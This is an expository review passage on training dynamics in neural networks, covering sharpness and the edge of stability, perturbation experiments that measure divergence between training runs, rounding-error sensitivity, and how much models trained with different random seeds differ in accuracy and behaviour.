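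With two weights, the sharpness can exceed the limit at every step without causing chaos. In one example, each weight has its own double-well loss, the two losses are added, and the weights start out of phase, so that one is at 0.81 whenever the other is at 1.12. The sharpness is then always 2.74, 50 per cent above the limit, but errors still shrink by 82 per cent every two steps because the steepest direction alternates between the weights. An error in either weight doubles in size on one step and is multiplied by −0.09 on the next. Inferring chaos from high sharpness is therefore valid only if the perturbation stays lined up with the steep directions.

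Farid found something similar in a real but very small network, a transformer with one block and a width of 32, trained on full batches of random symbol sequences. In 26 runs at the edge of stability, the sharpness was 5 to 14 per cent above the limit of 2/η, and two to six eigenvalues of the Hessian exceeded that limit at every step examined. But the average curvature along the steps equalled 2/η to within 0.2 per cent in every run, as Litman's identity predicts.

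If a perturbation had stayed in the steepest direction, two steps would have multiplied it by between 1.21 and 1.64. The largest multiplier Farid measured over two steps, averaged along the run, was between 0.9998 and 1.019. At 1.019, a perturbation takes about 1,500 steps to grow a millionfold. It would take 56 steps if the sharpness were 14 per cent above the limit and the perturbation stayed in the steepest direction. The steepest directions at consecutive steps were typically 86 degrees apart, which helps explain the difference.

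Farid describes these dynamics as neutral or weakly chaotic. Other transformers may behave differently, but the result shows that excess sharpness can greatly overstate the growth of errors in a network that trains successfully. It also limits where Gan's theorem applies, because the theorem assumes a single steepest direction. Having several nearly equal eigenvalues also makes the sharpness hard to measure. Power iteration, a common method that repeatedly multiplies a vector by the Hessian, gave an excess of only 2 to 7 per cent when Farid started each calculation from the previous step's answer.

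In a wider sweep of 56 learning rates, the loss alternated almost perfectly from step to step at the smallest rates and became more irregular as the rate rose. Training used full batches, so sampling noise can't explain the irregularity, but irregular motion isn't necessarily chaotic. Near the largest usable rates, the outcome could depend on small changes in the learning rate. With one random seed, a run at 1.68 diverged while a run at 2.47 trained. High sharpness and an irregular loss are good reasons to measure the exponent, but they don't establish chaos without that measurement.

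### Random attractors and the sharpness dimension

If training is chaotic, the final weights depend partly on when it happened to stop. Tuci and colleagues therefore study the whole set of weights that training can reach in the long run. This set, called a random attractor, is where many copies of a network would be now if they had started from different weights in the distant past and trained on the same sequence of minibatches. If errors shrink in every direction, the set is a single point that moves as new minibatches arrive. If errors grow in some directions and shrink in others, repeated stretching and folding can turn the set into a fractal. In one illustration with two weights and shared random noise, 600,000 copies collapsed onto thin filaments within 250 steps.

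The sharpness dimension is an upper bound on the fractal dimension of this set. It is calculated from the factors by which one training step stretches or shrinks perturbations in different directions, ordered from largest to smallest. Each position in this order has a rate, which is the logarithm of the factor, maximized over the attractor and then averaged over minibatches. The rates are added in order for as long as the total stays at or above zero. The dimension is the number of rates added, plus their total divided by the absolute value of the next rate. For rates of 0.2, −0.1 and −0.4, the first two add up to 0.1, so the dimension is 2 + 0.1/0.4 = 2.25.

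A positive top rate, which Tuci and colleagues treat as a sign of chaos, can occur even when errors die out in the long run, because each rate is a worst case over single steps. For example, the out-of-phase double wells have rates of 0.70 and −2.41 on their two-point cycle. These rates give the cycle a sharpness dimension of 1.29, although errors shrink and a set of two points has dimension zero.

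The main theorem limits the largest gap between the loss on new data and the training loss anywhere on the attractor. With high probability, and for any sufficiently small δ, the gap is at most

2Gδ + 4B √(D log(1/δ)/n) + (I + log(1/ζ) + CB²)/√n

Here D is the sharpness dimension, n the number of training examples, B the largest possible loss and G a limit on how fast the loss changes with the weights. I measures how much information the attractor contains about the training data, C is a constant, and ζ is part of the allowed probability of failure. The number of weights doesn't appear in the bound but can still affect it through D, because each flat direction has a rate of zero and so adds 1 to the dimension. With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the middle term alone exceeds B unless D is below about 800. Many networks have far more flat directions than that, so the bound gives no useful guarantee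 for them.

The theorem also needs strong assumptions. The loss must be bounded, which rules out cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. The training map must be twice differentiable, which rules out networks with ReLU activations, whose slope jumps at zero. The map must have a unique, bounded attractor, on which no step flattens any direction completely. The long-run growth rates must be the same, to leading order, everywhere on the attractor. A second version of the theorem replaces the information term with a stability condition.

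The experiments tested whether the sharpness dimension correctly ranks trained networks by their generalisation gap, the difference between their training and test results. In a three-layer MNIST network with 12,960 weights, trained with 25 combinations of learning rate and batch size, the sharpness dimension correlated with the gap better than the alternatives. The top rate alone had a weak negative correlation with the gap. In a five-layer network with 278,800 weights, an approximate version of the sharpness dimension had the highest overall correlation, but another measure did slightly better when only the learning rate or only the batch size varied.

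Tuci and colleagues also trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, from scratch on a small collection of Wikipedia articles. The smoothed estimates of the dimension had the most consistent positive correlations with the gap across three optimisers. Ordinary sharpness had a strong negative correlation with the gap under AdamW, the variant of Adam common in language-model training. These results support using the dimension to compare training settings, but they don't establish that the networks trained chaotically, because the researchers estimated single-step stretching rates and did not measure a long-run Lyapunov exponent.

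### Lowering the learning rate

Lowering the learning rate can stop chaos without removing the differences it has already amplified. In the double well, reducing the rate from 2 to 0.5 stops the chaos at once, and the weight converges to a minimum determined by the sign of u at the moment of the change. Two runs that began 0.000001 apart are practically unrelated after 20 steps at the higher rate, so they have about an even chance of ending in different minima. Both runs finish with zero loss, and any new error dies out, but their weights can still be 2 units apart. To find such differences, an experimenter has to perturb a run before the learning rate falls and compare the runs after training ends.

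## Perturbing a real training run and measuring the divergence

A spawn-and-perturb experiment makes this comparison on a real network. The experimenter copies a partly trained network, changes one copy slightly, and trains both to the end with identical randomness. The method needs no Hessian and no assumptions about the loss, and each perturbation requires one extra training run.

In experiments published in 2020, Jonathan Frankle and colleagues copied a partly trained network and gave each copy different minibatch noise from then on. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recounts, copies made early in training could end in different basins (low-loss regions with higher ground between them), while copies made later tended to end in the same one. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeats the experiment with a 110-layer image network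 and finds the same trend. The shift toward ending in the same basin comes early compared with the time a network takes to converge.

When the two copies train with separate noise, new differences keep arising after the split and obscure the growth of the early ones. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *The Butterfly Effect* by making a single perturbation and then training both copies on the same minibatches.

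### The procedure

1. Fix every source of randomness: the starting weights, the order of the minibatches, any random changes to the training images, and the order of the arithmetic on the hardware.
2. Train the network to step t.
3. Copy it, along with anything the optimiser stores between steps, such as momentum.
4. Add a perturbation of a chosen size and direction to the weights of one copy.
5. Train both copies to the end on the same minibatches.
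6. Compare them.

Deterministic arithmetic matters because graphics processors often add numbers in an order that varies from run to run, and the rounding error depends on the order. New errors then enter at every step. The smallest perturbation that Kwok and colleagues made was well below this noise, and without deterministic arithmetic the copies could have separated with no perturbation at all. As a control, they trained two unperturbed copies and checked that they stayed identical to the last bit. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) compared cryptographic hashes of the weights just before their perturbation, and the hashes matched even across two machines.

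Kwok and colleagues express the size of a perturbation as a percentage of the overall size of the network's random starting weights. They use two kinds of perturbation. A batch perturbation follows the gradient of one extra minibatch, a direction that training might well have taken. A Gaussian perturbation adds random numbers scaled to each layer's starting weights, which spreads it over many more directions. Varying t shows when in training the network is sensitive.

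They compared the trained copies in four ways.

| Measure | Calculation | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight distance | Length of the difference between the two sets of weights | Counts movement that doesn't change the outputs |
| Loss barrier | Largest rise in loss along the straight line between them | Can be zero for networks that treat individual examples differently |
| Barrier after matching | The same, after reordering one network's neurons to resemble the other's | The matching algorithm may miss the best order |
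| Representational similarity (angular CKA) | An angle comparing how the two networks' last hidden layers relate the same inputs to one another; 0 means identical | Similar representations don't guarantee a low barrier |

For weights w and w′, the barrier is the largest value, for α between 0 and 1, of

L(αw + (1−α)w′) − αL(w) − (1−α)L(w′)

Kwok and colleagues evaluated it at 11 evenly spaced points. A narrow peak between two points would escape such a grid.

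Matching is needed because reordering a network's hidden neurons doesn't change the function it computes. Take a network with two hidden neurons that outputs max(0, w₁x) + max(0, w₂x). It computes |x| with weights (1, −1) and also with (−1, 1). Halfway between them, both weights are 0, so the output is always 0. If the training inputs are −1 and 1 and the correct output is 1 for both, the squared error is 0 at both ends and 1 in the middle. The two networks behave identically but have a barrier of 1 between them, and swapping the neurons of one network removes it.

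Finding the right order in a large network is hard. *BUMP* (2026) notes that a well-known matching algorithm at first worked only on networks with layer normalisation that were 16 to 32 times wider than the baseline. Later work extended matching to other kinds of normalisation, and transformers required a broader class of rearrangements. A barrier that survives matching is therefore weak evidence that two networks differ in function. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that even a barrier of zero doesn't guarantee the same internal mechanism.

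### One weight at the start of training

In their main experiments, Kwok and colleagues trained ResNet-20, an image network with about a million weights, for 25,000 steps on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A batch perturbation of 0.01 per cent at initialisation led to a large barrier at the end of training, as did changing a single weight by about 0.01 per cent of its typical starting size. The networks still reached about 89 per cent test accuracy, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the divergence.

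Sensitivity then fell quickly. The same perturbations produced much smaller barriers when applied after about 125 steps, or 0.5 per cent of the way through training. The learning rate was still rising then, as part of a 500-step warmup, so smaller updates can't explain the drop. Halfway through training, only perturbations of about 10 per cent left any barrier.

At initialisation, Gaussian and batch perturbations both led to high barriers. Later in training, the network tolerated Gaussian perturbations better than batch perturbations of the same size, so a test that uses only Gaussian perturbations could underestimate the network's sensitivity to the changes that training makes.

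Reordering the neurons did not lower the barriers. Kwok and colleagues argue that the copies had therefore learned different functions, since the reordering algorithm usually lowers the barrier somewhat even between networks with unrelated starting weights. The copies' representations also differed more where the barriers were higher, which supports this argument. They also repeated the 2020 design, in which each copy gets different noise after the split, and found barriers at least as high as those from one perturbation the size of a single step's minibatch noise. A spawn-and-perturb result is therefore best read as a lower bound on the divergence in ordinary training.

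Extending the warm-up from 2 to 20 per cent of training lowered the barriers, and a shallower, wider network with a similar number of weights was even more stable. Combining the two changes gave the most stable training but did not eliminate the barriers caused by perturbations at initialisation. Training was less stable with Adam than with SGD, though the learning rates also differed.

The paper's main text reports that larger batches improve stability and that weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) reduces it, but its appendix reports the opposite for both. The large-batch runs were also shorter, at 10,000 steps compared with 25,000 for the standard batch size. Anyone who needs to know the effect of either setting would need to measure it on their own network.

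### Fine-tuning and ensembles

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing network on a new task. Because the weights are no longer random at the start, one would expect it to be stable, and for image networks it largely was. Kwok and colleagues trained a larger network, ResNet-50, on CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. With perturbations of up to 1 per cent, the barriers rounded to zero.

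The weights still moved far apart, although the perturbation had no visible effect on the barrier. A perturbation of 0.001 per cent near the start of fine-tuning led to a final distance of 39.4, and one a thousand times larger led to 40.4. The smaller perturbation still led to a distance of 38.0 when it was applied a tenth of the way through fine-tuning. The gain in the weights was therefore very large and nearly inversely proportional to the size of the perturbation.

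Longer pre-training did not always lower the barriers. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT from checkpoints saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pre-training. On two of the five tasks, the last checkpoint had the highest barriers but also the best accuracy. OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, showed the same pattern when fine-tuned on mathematics problems. A vision transformer with extra training on a second set of labelled images had barriers about ten times as high as the version without it. Kwok and colleagues suggest that a network may overfit its pre-training data and become brittle, but they didn't test this explanation. Each fine-tuning result averages only two runs.

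Whether divergence is a problem depends on how the copies will be used. Averaging their weights requires a low barrier between them. An ensemble, which averages their outputs, benefits if the copies make different mistakes. For ResNet-20, an ensemble of the original and the perturbed copy had higher test accuracy when their representations differed more. Vision transformers fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 did not show this trend, so deliberate perturbation is not yet a reliable way to build better ensembles.

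### A boundary between two phases

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, used a perturbation of size 10⁻⁷ and varied the steps at which they applied it and compared the copies. For VGG-16, another image network, high barriers appeared only if the perturbation came within the first 2,500 steps and the comparison came after step 2,500. The share of test images on which the copies disagreed followed a similar pattern. For ResNet-20, the boundary lay between 100 and 500 steps, close to where Kwok and colleagues found the sharp drop.

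Zhou and colleagues looked for the same boundary in a single unperturbed run, using the neural tangent kernel. Each entry in this matrix describes how a small training step on one example changes the model's output on another. The kernel changed rapidly before the boundary, then kept changing within a narrow range of directions. These later changes still mattered, because freezing the kernel too early reduced test accuracy. The results suggest a way to estimate when the sensitive period ends with little computation, although the researchers tested it only on image classifiers.

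The boundary also depends on the size of the perturbation. A network that stays in the same basin after a change of 10⁻⁷ may still end in another after a change of 10 per cent, as ResNet-20 did even halfway through training. The boundary is therefore more accurately described as a threshold that rises during training than as a switch from an unstable phase to a stable one. In small-scale experiments, *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) also found lower barriers when the perturbation came later. The experiments temporarily changed the regularisation in networks that learn to generalise long after they fit the training data.

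### Errors in the last bit

Rounding is a natural source of perturbations of about this size. In *A PDE-based Explanation of Extreme Numerical Sensitivities and Edge of Stability* (2024), which extends their 2022 paper, Sun, Lao and colleagues changed only the rounding of each update. They computed (η/k) × (kg) instead of ηg, where g is the gradient or momentum and k is a small odd number. The two expressions are mathematically equal, but in 32-bit arithmetic they can differ in the last bit, a relative error of about 10⁻⁷.

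Computers store numbers in base 2, so multiplying and dividing by 2 changes no digits, and k = 6 should give exactly the same run as k = 3. It did, and repeated runs with the same k also gave identical results. The different results for k = 3 and k = 5 must therefore come from rounding.

Sun and colleagues trained ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 with six values of k and six minibatch orders. Changing k, which affects only rounding, varied test accuracy by an average standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points, or about 16 of the 10,000 test images. Changing the minibatch order gave 0.17 points, although it disturbs the gradient about 200 million times as much. For one minibatch order, accuracy differed by 0.88 points between the best and worst values of k. The pattern held for another network, another dataset and Adam. The kink at zero in the network's activation function was not the cause, because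 the pattern also held with a smooth activation function.

Higher precision did not help either. In 64-bit arithmetic the rounding error is about 500 million times smaller, but the standard deviation was 0.15 points. With a very low learning rate of 0.000003, the difference between the weights shrank instead of growing. This identifies the learning rate as a cause, but such a low rate is not a practical remedy because it is about 32,000 times lower than the standard rate of 0.1 and would need proportionally more steps to make the same progress.

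To explain the effect, Sun and colleagues treat a convolution kernel, the small grid of weights that an image network slides across a picture, as a continuous function. Gradient descent then resembles the step-by-step simulation of a physical process such as heat flow, where engineers know that too long a time step makes rounding errors explode. For a one-layer network whose activation is near its switching point, each step multiplies an error of spatial frequency ω by

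A(ω) = 1 − η(α + ½aβ|Î(ω)|²)

Here α is the weight decay, a is the prediction minus the correct label, β sets how abruptly the activation switches, and |Î(ω)| is the strength of frequency ω in the image. Errors grow wherever A is below −1 or above 1. If a is negative, A can exceed 1 at any learning rate unless the weight decay is large enough to offset it.

The growth eventually stops because it changes the kernel, which moves the activation away from its switching point. Once the activation is clearly off, only weight decay acts and the multiplier is 1 − ηα. The data can then push the activation back towards the switching point, where errors grow again. Sun and colleagues call this a restrained instability because it affects only some kernels some of the time.

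To test the idea, they trained the one-layer network on a single image with α = 20. Below a learning rate η of 0.03, rounding errors died out. Between 0.03 and 0.1, the loss oscillated without diverging, and the rounding error grew quickly before levelling off. At 0.07, for example, errors shrink when the activation is off because the multiplier is then −0.4. Above 0.1, training diverged. The sharpness rose above 2/η only in the oscillating runs, which links the error growth to the edge of stability.

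This explanation is convincing for the small network. The evidence for it in ResNet-56 is that errors also grow early, level off later and disappear at a low enough learning rate, but other mechanisms could produce the same pattern. Because the rounding errors entered at every step, the accuracy results can't show when in training the network was most sensitive to them.

### Language models

Two studies from 2026 ran similar experiments while training language models. Speck and Shepard changed the data instead of the weights. They trained GPT-2 for 9,536 steps and, at step 200, replaced one of the 256 text sequences in the minibatch. They tested three different replacements with eight random seeds, and compared each run with an otherwise identical run without the replacement.

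| Comparison | Final weight distance | Loss barrier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perturbed run and its twin | 235 | 0.15 |
| Two unperturbed runs with different seeds | 533 | 4.93 |

One sequence moved the weights 44 per cent as far as a new seed did, but produced a loss barrier only 3 per cent as high. Speck and Shepard conclude that the model moved but stayed within its basin. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because differences in neuron order inflate the distance between seeds, and a practical ceiling on the loss limits the barrier between them.

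A new sequence of random characters moved the weights about as far as one of fluent prose, so the content hardly mattered. Fifty steps after seeing a prose passage, the model predicted it slightly better than a model that had seen a different one. By the end of training, this advantage was too small to detect, although the weight distance had grown. A large weight distance after replacing one example is therefore poor evidence of what the model retained from the new one.

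In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) perturbed a 77-million-weight model at ten points in a 5,000-step run. They used AdamW, which keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square. Two copies of the model with the same weights but different averages take different steps, so the researchers perturbed the weights and each average separately. The three perturbations had similar effects on later updates. With Muon, an optimiser that stores momentum but no average of squares, perturbing the momentum had about as much effect as perturbing the weights.

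Perturbing the weights by a relative 10⁻⁵ at step 2,000 changed the model's most likely next token at 35.7 per cent of positions 200 steps later, but barely changed the validation loss. By then, the difference between the perturbed and unperturbed copies' updates was 96 per cent of the size of an update. After the same perturbation at step 4,000, the difference was only 4 per cent of the size of an update.

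Step 2,000 is 40 per cent of the way through the run, far later than the sensitive period in image networks. In two other runs, the most sensitive checkpoints were at steps 1,500 and 3,500. These findings may be compatible with the earlier results, because Liu and colleagues measured updates and predictions soon after the perturbation, whereas Kwok and colleagues measured barriers at the end of training. Two copies can differ on many nearly tied predictions and still lie in the same basin.

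Liu and colleagues also propose a sensitivity score, which estimates how strongly the next few updates respond to a small change in the weights. Across the ten checkpoints, however, the final difference between updates correlated much more strongly with the learning rate (0.98) than with the score (0.64). Adding the score to simple statistics, such as the learning rate and update size, did not consistently improve predictions for a run with a new seed. Much of the variation between checkpoints may therefore reflect the learning rate schedule.

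The effect was much smaller in a larger model. In a version of OLMo with 1.5 billion weights, perturbations changed about 2.3 per cent of the model's most likely tokens after 200 steps of continued training, and about the same share after 1,000. The two models also differed in their data and training recipe, so this comparison can't show that larger models are more stable.

To reduce the disagreement, Liu and colleagues lowered the learning rate and damped AdamW's stored averages during the intervals with the highest scores. This cut the disagreement at step 2,000 from 35.7 to 0.8 per cent, but raised the final validation loss from 3.92 to 4.03 and made each step about 21 per cent slower. Applying the same damping where the gradients were largest also cut the disagreement to 0.8 per cent, so the score adds little to the choice of when to damp.

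### Growth that is not exponential

Researchers often call the early part of training chaotic, and chaos requires nearby trajectories to separate exponentially. Kwok and colleagues tracked the weight distance and the barrier throughout ResNet-20 training, and neither grew exponentially. The curves were also nearly the same for every size of perturbation, whereas a linear approximation of training predicts a distance proportional to that size. Kwok and colleagues leave the cause open, but the other experiments suggest some candidates.

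The exponential stage may be too short to see on a plot of the whole run. In the run that Jiménez-González and colleagues show, exponential growth at a large learning rate lasted only about 30 steps. In one of Speck and Shepard's conditions, the average distance grew from 1.4 to 8.7 between 50 and 100 steps after the perturbation. The next 25-fold increase took 4,750 steps, but would have taken fewer than 90 at the earlier rate. Fast growth followed by levelling off would also explain why the final distance barely depends on the size of the perturbation, and why 64-bit arithmetic didn't help Sun and colleagues.

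The growth rate may also change during training, because the learning rate and the curvature both vary. A perturbation that always grows in proportion to its size may therefore not follow a single exponential. Once the copies are far apart, they also compute different gradients from the same minibatch, and these differences can keep increasing the distance, though much more slowly.

The starting weights might also lie close to a boundary between basins, like the top of the hump in the double well. A tiny push would then decide which basin the network enters, and later pushes would have little effect. This explanation doesn't require chaos, and it fits the rapid fall in barriers over the first 0.5 per cent of training. It fits the weight distances less well, since in the fine-tuned ResNet-50 those distances remained large even for small perturbations made later.

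The barrier depends on the loss at points between the two networks as well as the distance between them, so it needs a separate explanation. In the image networks trained from scratch, barriers rose with the final weight distance, but in fine-tuned BERT the two were almost unrelated. Even if the weight distance grew exponentially, the barrier would not necessarily do so.

"Sensitive" describes early training better than "chaotic" until someone measures a sustained positive Lyapunov exponent in such runs. Measuring the exponent from later checkpoints would also test the dividing-line explanation, because a single line near the starting weights can't make perturbations grow again from those checkpoints.

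## Judging whether runs with equal scores are equally good

A perturbation that moves the weights a long way does no harm if the resulting model is just as good. An experimenter can test this by training many models with the same recipe but different random seeds (the numbers that fix the starting weights and the order of the data), then comparing their average scores, their individual predictions, and their behaviour on inputs unlike the training data. Models that match on one of these measures can differ on the next.

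### Two models with 94 per cent accuracy

Two models that each classify 94 of 100 inputs correctly can disagree on as few as 0 inputs or as many as 12. They never disagree if they give the same wrong answers on the same six inputs, and they disagree on 12 if their mistakes fall on different inputs. If their mistakes were scattered independently, they would both be wrong on only 0.36 inputs on average, so they would disagree on between 11 and 12 inputs on average.

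Users of a photo search may not notice when runs with equal scores give different results. But if the models decide on loans or diagnoses, the random seed determines the result for up to 12 per cent of people. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) adds that near-optimal models can rely on different input features, so two models might agree on every test input and still disagree on new kinds of input.

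### Variation that a larger test set would remove

The argument that seed-to-seed variation is harmless is based on a large experiment. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan (2023) trained a small image network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 at each of several training lengths. After 64 epochs, the average accuracy was 94.42 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart.

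Jordan then split the 10,000 test images into two halves. If some seeds produced better networks, the runs that did well on one half should also have done well on the other. But the top quarter of runs on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 points. After four epochs, however, scores on the two halves were strongly correlated, so briefly trained networks did differ in quality.

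The fully trained networks behaved as if each test image were a separate biased coin. One image came out right in 36.2 per cent of runs and another in 60.7 per cent. If those outcomes were independent, both would be right in 21.97 per cent of runs, and the observed figure was 21.83. This suggests a way to estimate how much the runs differ in true accuracy, meaning accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images. Let εᵢ be the share of runs that get image i wrong, and n the number of test images. Then, apart from a factor very close to 1,

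true variance ≈ test-set variance − (1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

The subtracted term is the variance that independent coin flips would produce. For the 64-epoch runs, that variance gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the observed standard deviation is 0.149. Subtracting the variances leaves a true standard deviation of about 0.03 points.

Jordan also derived the size of the coin-flip noise from calibration. Take a task with two classes, yes and no, and let q be the share of runs that answer yes to a given input. The runs are calibrated as a group if, among all inputs with the same q, a fraction q really are yes. A run is wrong when it answers yes and the truth is no, which has probability q(1 − q), or the other way round, which has the same probability. The error rate is therefore the average of 2q(1 − q). Across runs, the variance of the right-or-wrong outcome on one input is q(1 − q),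 half as much. If errors are independent, the variance of the score on n inputs is

error rate / (2n)

For a 6 per cent error rate and 10,000 inputs, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.17 percentage points. Jordan checked it on 511 two-class tasks made by regrouping the CIFAR-10 classes, and it explained 99.6 per cent of the variation between tasks.

By the same reasoning, two runs give different answers with probability 2q(1 − q), so their average disagreement equals their error rate. Jiang and colleagues published this result in 2021. Two calibrated models that are each 94 per cent accurate should disagree on about 6 per cent of inputs, halfway between the extremes of 0 and 12 per cent.

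Calibration explains why test scores vary, but not why the true variance is so small. That variance is a separate term in the complete formula, and Jordan had to measure it. The result also concerns only average accuracy. Anyone relying on the answer for the image that 36.2 per cent of runs got right still depends on which run they use.

### Differences that a larger test set would reveal

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained a 14-layer image network to 90 per cent accuracy, 100 times per condition. Runs that differed in every source of randomness disagreed on 10.7 per cent of test images, and runs that differed only in the last bit of one starting weight disagreed on nearly as many, 10.6 per cent. Both figures are close to the 10 per cent that calibration predicts, so this amount of disagreement is expected. Fixing the seed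 therefore protects individual predictions only if nothing else in the pipeline changes. A linear model trained on the same data changed none of its predictions after a one-bit change.

Jordan found real differences in quality between runs in three settings. Doubling the learning rate from its best value raised the standard deviation of test accuracy only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated true variance rose fivefold. Fine-tuning BERT-large 1,000 times to recognise paraphrases gave a true spread of 2.08 points, ten times that of the smaller BERT-base. Among 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the true spread was 0.034 points on ordinary test images but 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object.

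*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) examines that last pattern. A training pipeline is underspecified if it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. The earlier model with an input that was always zero in training is a simple case, because the data don't constrain that input's weight. The defect varies with the seed, unlike in the more familiar problem of a misleading dataset, which would give every run the same defect.

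D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the seed, and ran them on several stress tests. Most of the tests used digitally altered copies of the ordinary test images. The exception was ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings.

| Test images | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation across runs (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 | 0.1 |
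| ObjectNet | 25.9 | 0.2 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 |
| Pixelation | 19.7 | 2.4 |

The ImageNet test set has 50,000 images, so independent errors could explain a spread of at most 0.18 points on the pixelated versions. The observed spread was 13 times that. A run's ordinary score also barely predicted its score on the altered images.

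These results fit well with Jordan's. D'Amour and colleagues found that the spread in scores was consistent with randomly scattered errors on the ordinary ImageNet test (p = 0.20) but not on ObjectNet (p = 0.002). Their figures for disagreement are weaker evidence. Pairs of runs disagreed on 16 per cent of ImageNet images and 51 per cent of ObjectNet images, but the error rates were also higher on ObjectNet, at 74 per cent compared with 24 per cent. Disagreement was about two thirds of the error rate on both tests, so the increase may largely reflect the harder test.

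The medical examples in the same study vary in strength. Ten models for detecting diabetic eye disease differed more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of them had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one. For ten models that classify skin conditions, most of the extra variation within skin types could have been sampling noise. Only one skin type showed a more systematic difference (p = 0.03), in an analysis that D'Amour and colleagues describe as exploratory.

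Language models gave clearer results. The researchers pre-trained BERT-large five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The models' scores, measured as correlation with human ratings, stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. But the correlation between their judgements and the share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and it was only weakly related to the score. A user could not have found a model without this shortcut by picking the highest score.

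### Accurate classifiers that a tiny change can flip

Stress tests use inputs that look different from the training data. Two equally accurate models can also differ on inputs almost identical to it. Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues (2023), in *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning*, proved this for networks that answer yes or no according to whether a final number reaches zero. They construct a large family of data distributions in which the two classes are always at least a fixed distance apart. For each of them, two networks with the same architecture exist. Both classify all the training and validation data correctly, but they respond differently to small changes:

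- The unstable network changes its answer on nearly half of these examples after an arbitrarily small change to the input.
- The stable network keeps its answer on every example under any change up to a fixed size.

With 10,000 examples, for instance, the first network is unstable on at least 4,800 of them with probability above 99.9 per cent. The harmful changes are also easy to find. If the input has ten components, a small random change to it flips the answer on a vulnerable example at least 99.9 per cent of the time.

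A version with one input shows how this can happen. Suppose the data contain only the inputs 1 (yes) and 3 (no), and a model answers yes when b(c − x) is at least zero, where b is a small positive number and c is a threshold. Thresholds of 1 and 2 both classify the data perfectly. With c = 1, an input of 1.0001 gets the wrong answer. With c = 2, either input can move by any amount less than 1 without changing the answer. The two models are b − bx and 2b − bx, so their weights differ only by b, which can be arbitrarily small. In the theorem too, the weights of the stable and unstable networks can be arbitrarily close, and keeping the weights small does not prevent instability.

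This is an existence result for specially constructed data. It doesn't show that training tends to find the unstable network, or that natural data resemble the construction. The loss in the theorem depends only on the predicted class, so it is zero for both networks. Cross-entropy also depends on the underlying number, and would push the threshold in the small example away from 1. Bastounis and colleagues suggest that training on slightly altered copies of each input might help, but inputs with many components have too many possible alterations to check. Their theorem also covers networks that pass a robustness check on all available data but can still fail on a future example.

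### Language models trained from several seeds

Training a language model repeatedly is expensive, so the best evidence comes from small ones. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, with ten seeds each. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across seeds, except for two of the largest models, whose loss spiked during training. The weight statistics of these two runs departed from those of the others long before their scores dropped. This has limited use as an early warning, because reliable predictions of the final score needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

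Agreement on individual answers was only moderate. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, settled at about 0.5. On questions with four equally common answers, that would mean two runs gave the same answer 62.5 per cent of the time. Considerable disagreement is expected because small models get many questions wrong.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used the same models to measure how much the next-token probabilities of two seeds differed over training. The models grew more alike until about step 256, as they learned how common each word is. Between steps 256 and 2,000 they moved sharply apart as they began to use context. After that the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest hardly did. The loss fell throughout, so models can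 improve and diverge at the same time. By the end, predictions of common words and of function words such as "the" were fairly similar, but predictions of rare words were further apart than at the start.

Recent experiments show failures at each level:

- **Average score.** *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports eight runs of one ordinary recipe. Five reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) between 19.0 and 19.7, and the other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5.
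- **Stability across tasks.** Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds per task. On a task of spotting duplicate questions, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.07 points and pairs of runs agreed on 96 per cent of inputs. On a small test of logical inference, the standard deviation was 18 points and agreement was 72 per cent.
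- **Conclusions about a method.** *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested the effect of first training on artificial sequences. Across three seeds the average gain on downstream tasks was 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, but the effect on a grammar benchmark ranged from −0.3 to +0.9.

### How many seeds a comparison needs

If scores vary between seeds with standard deviation σ, the difference between two single runs of the same recipe has standard deviation √2·σ. In 95 per cent of cases, the two scores differ by less than 1.96 times that, or 2.77σ. Jordan's image network has σ = 0.15 points, so a difference of less than 0.42 points between single runs of two recipes is too small to show that either is better.

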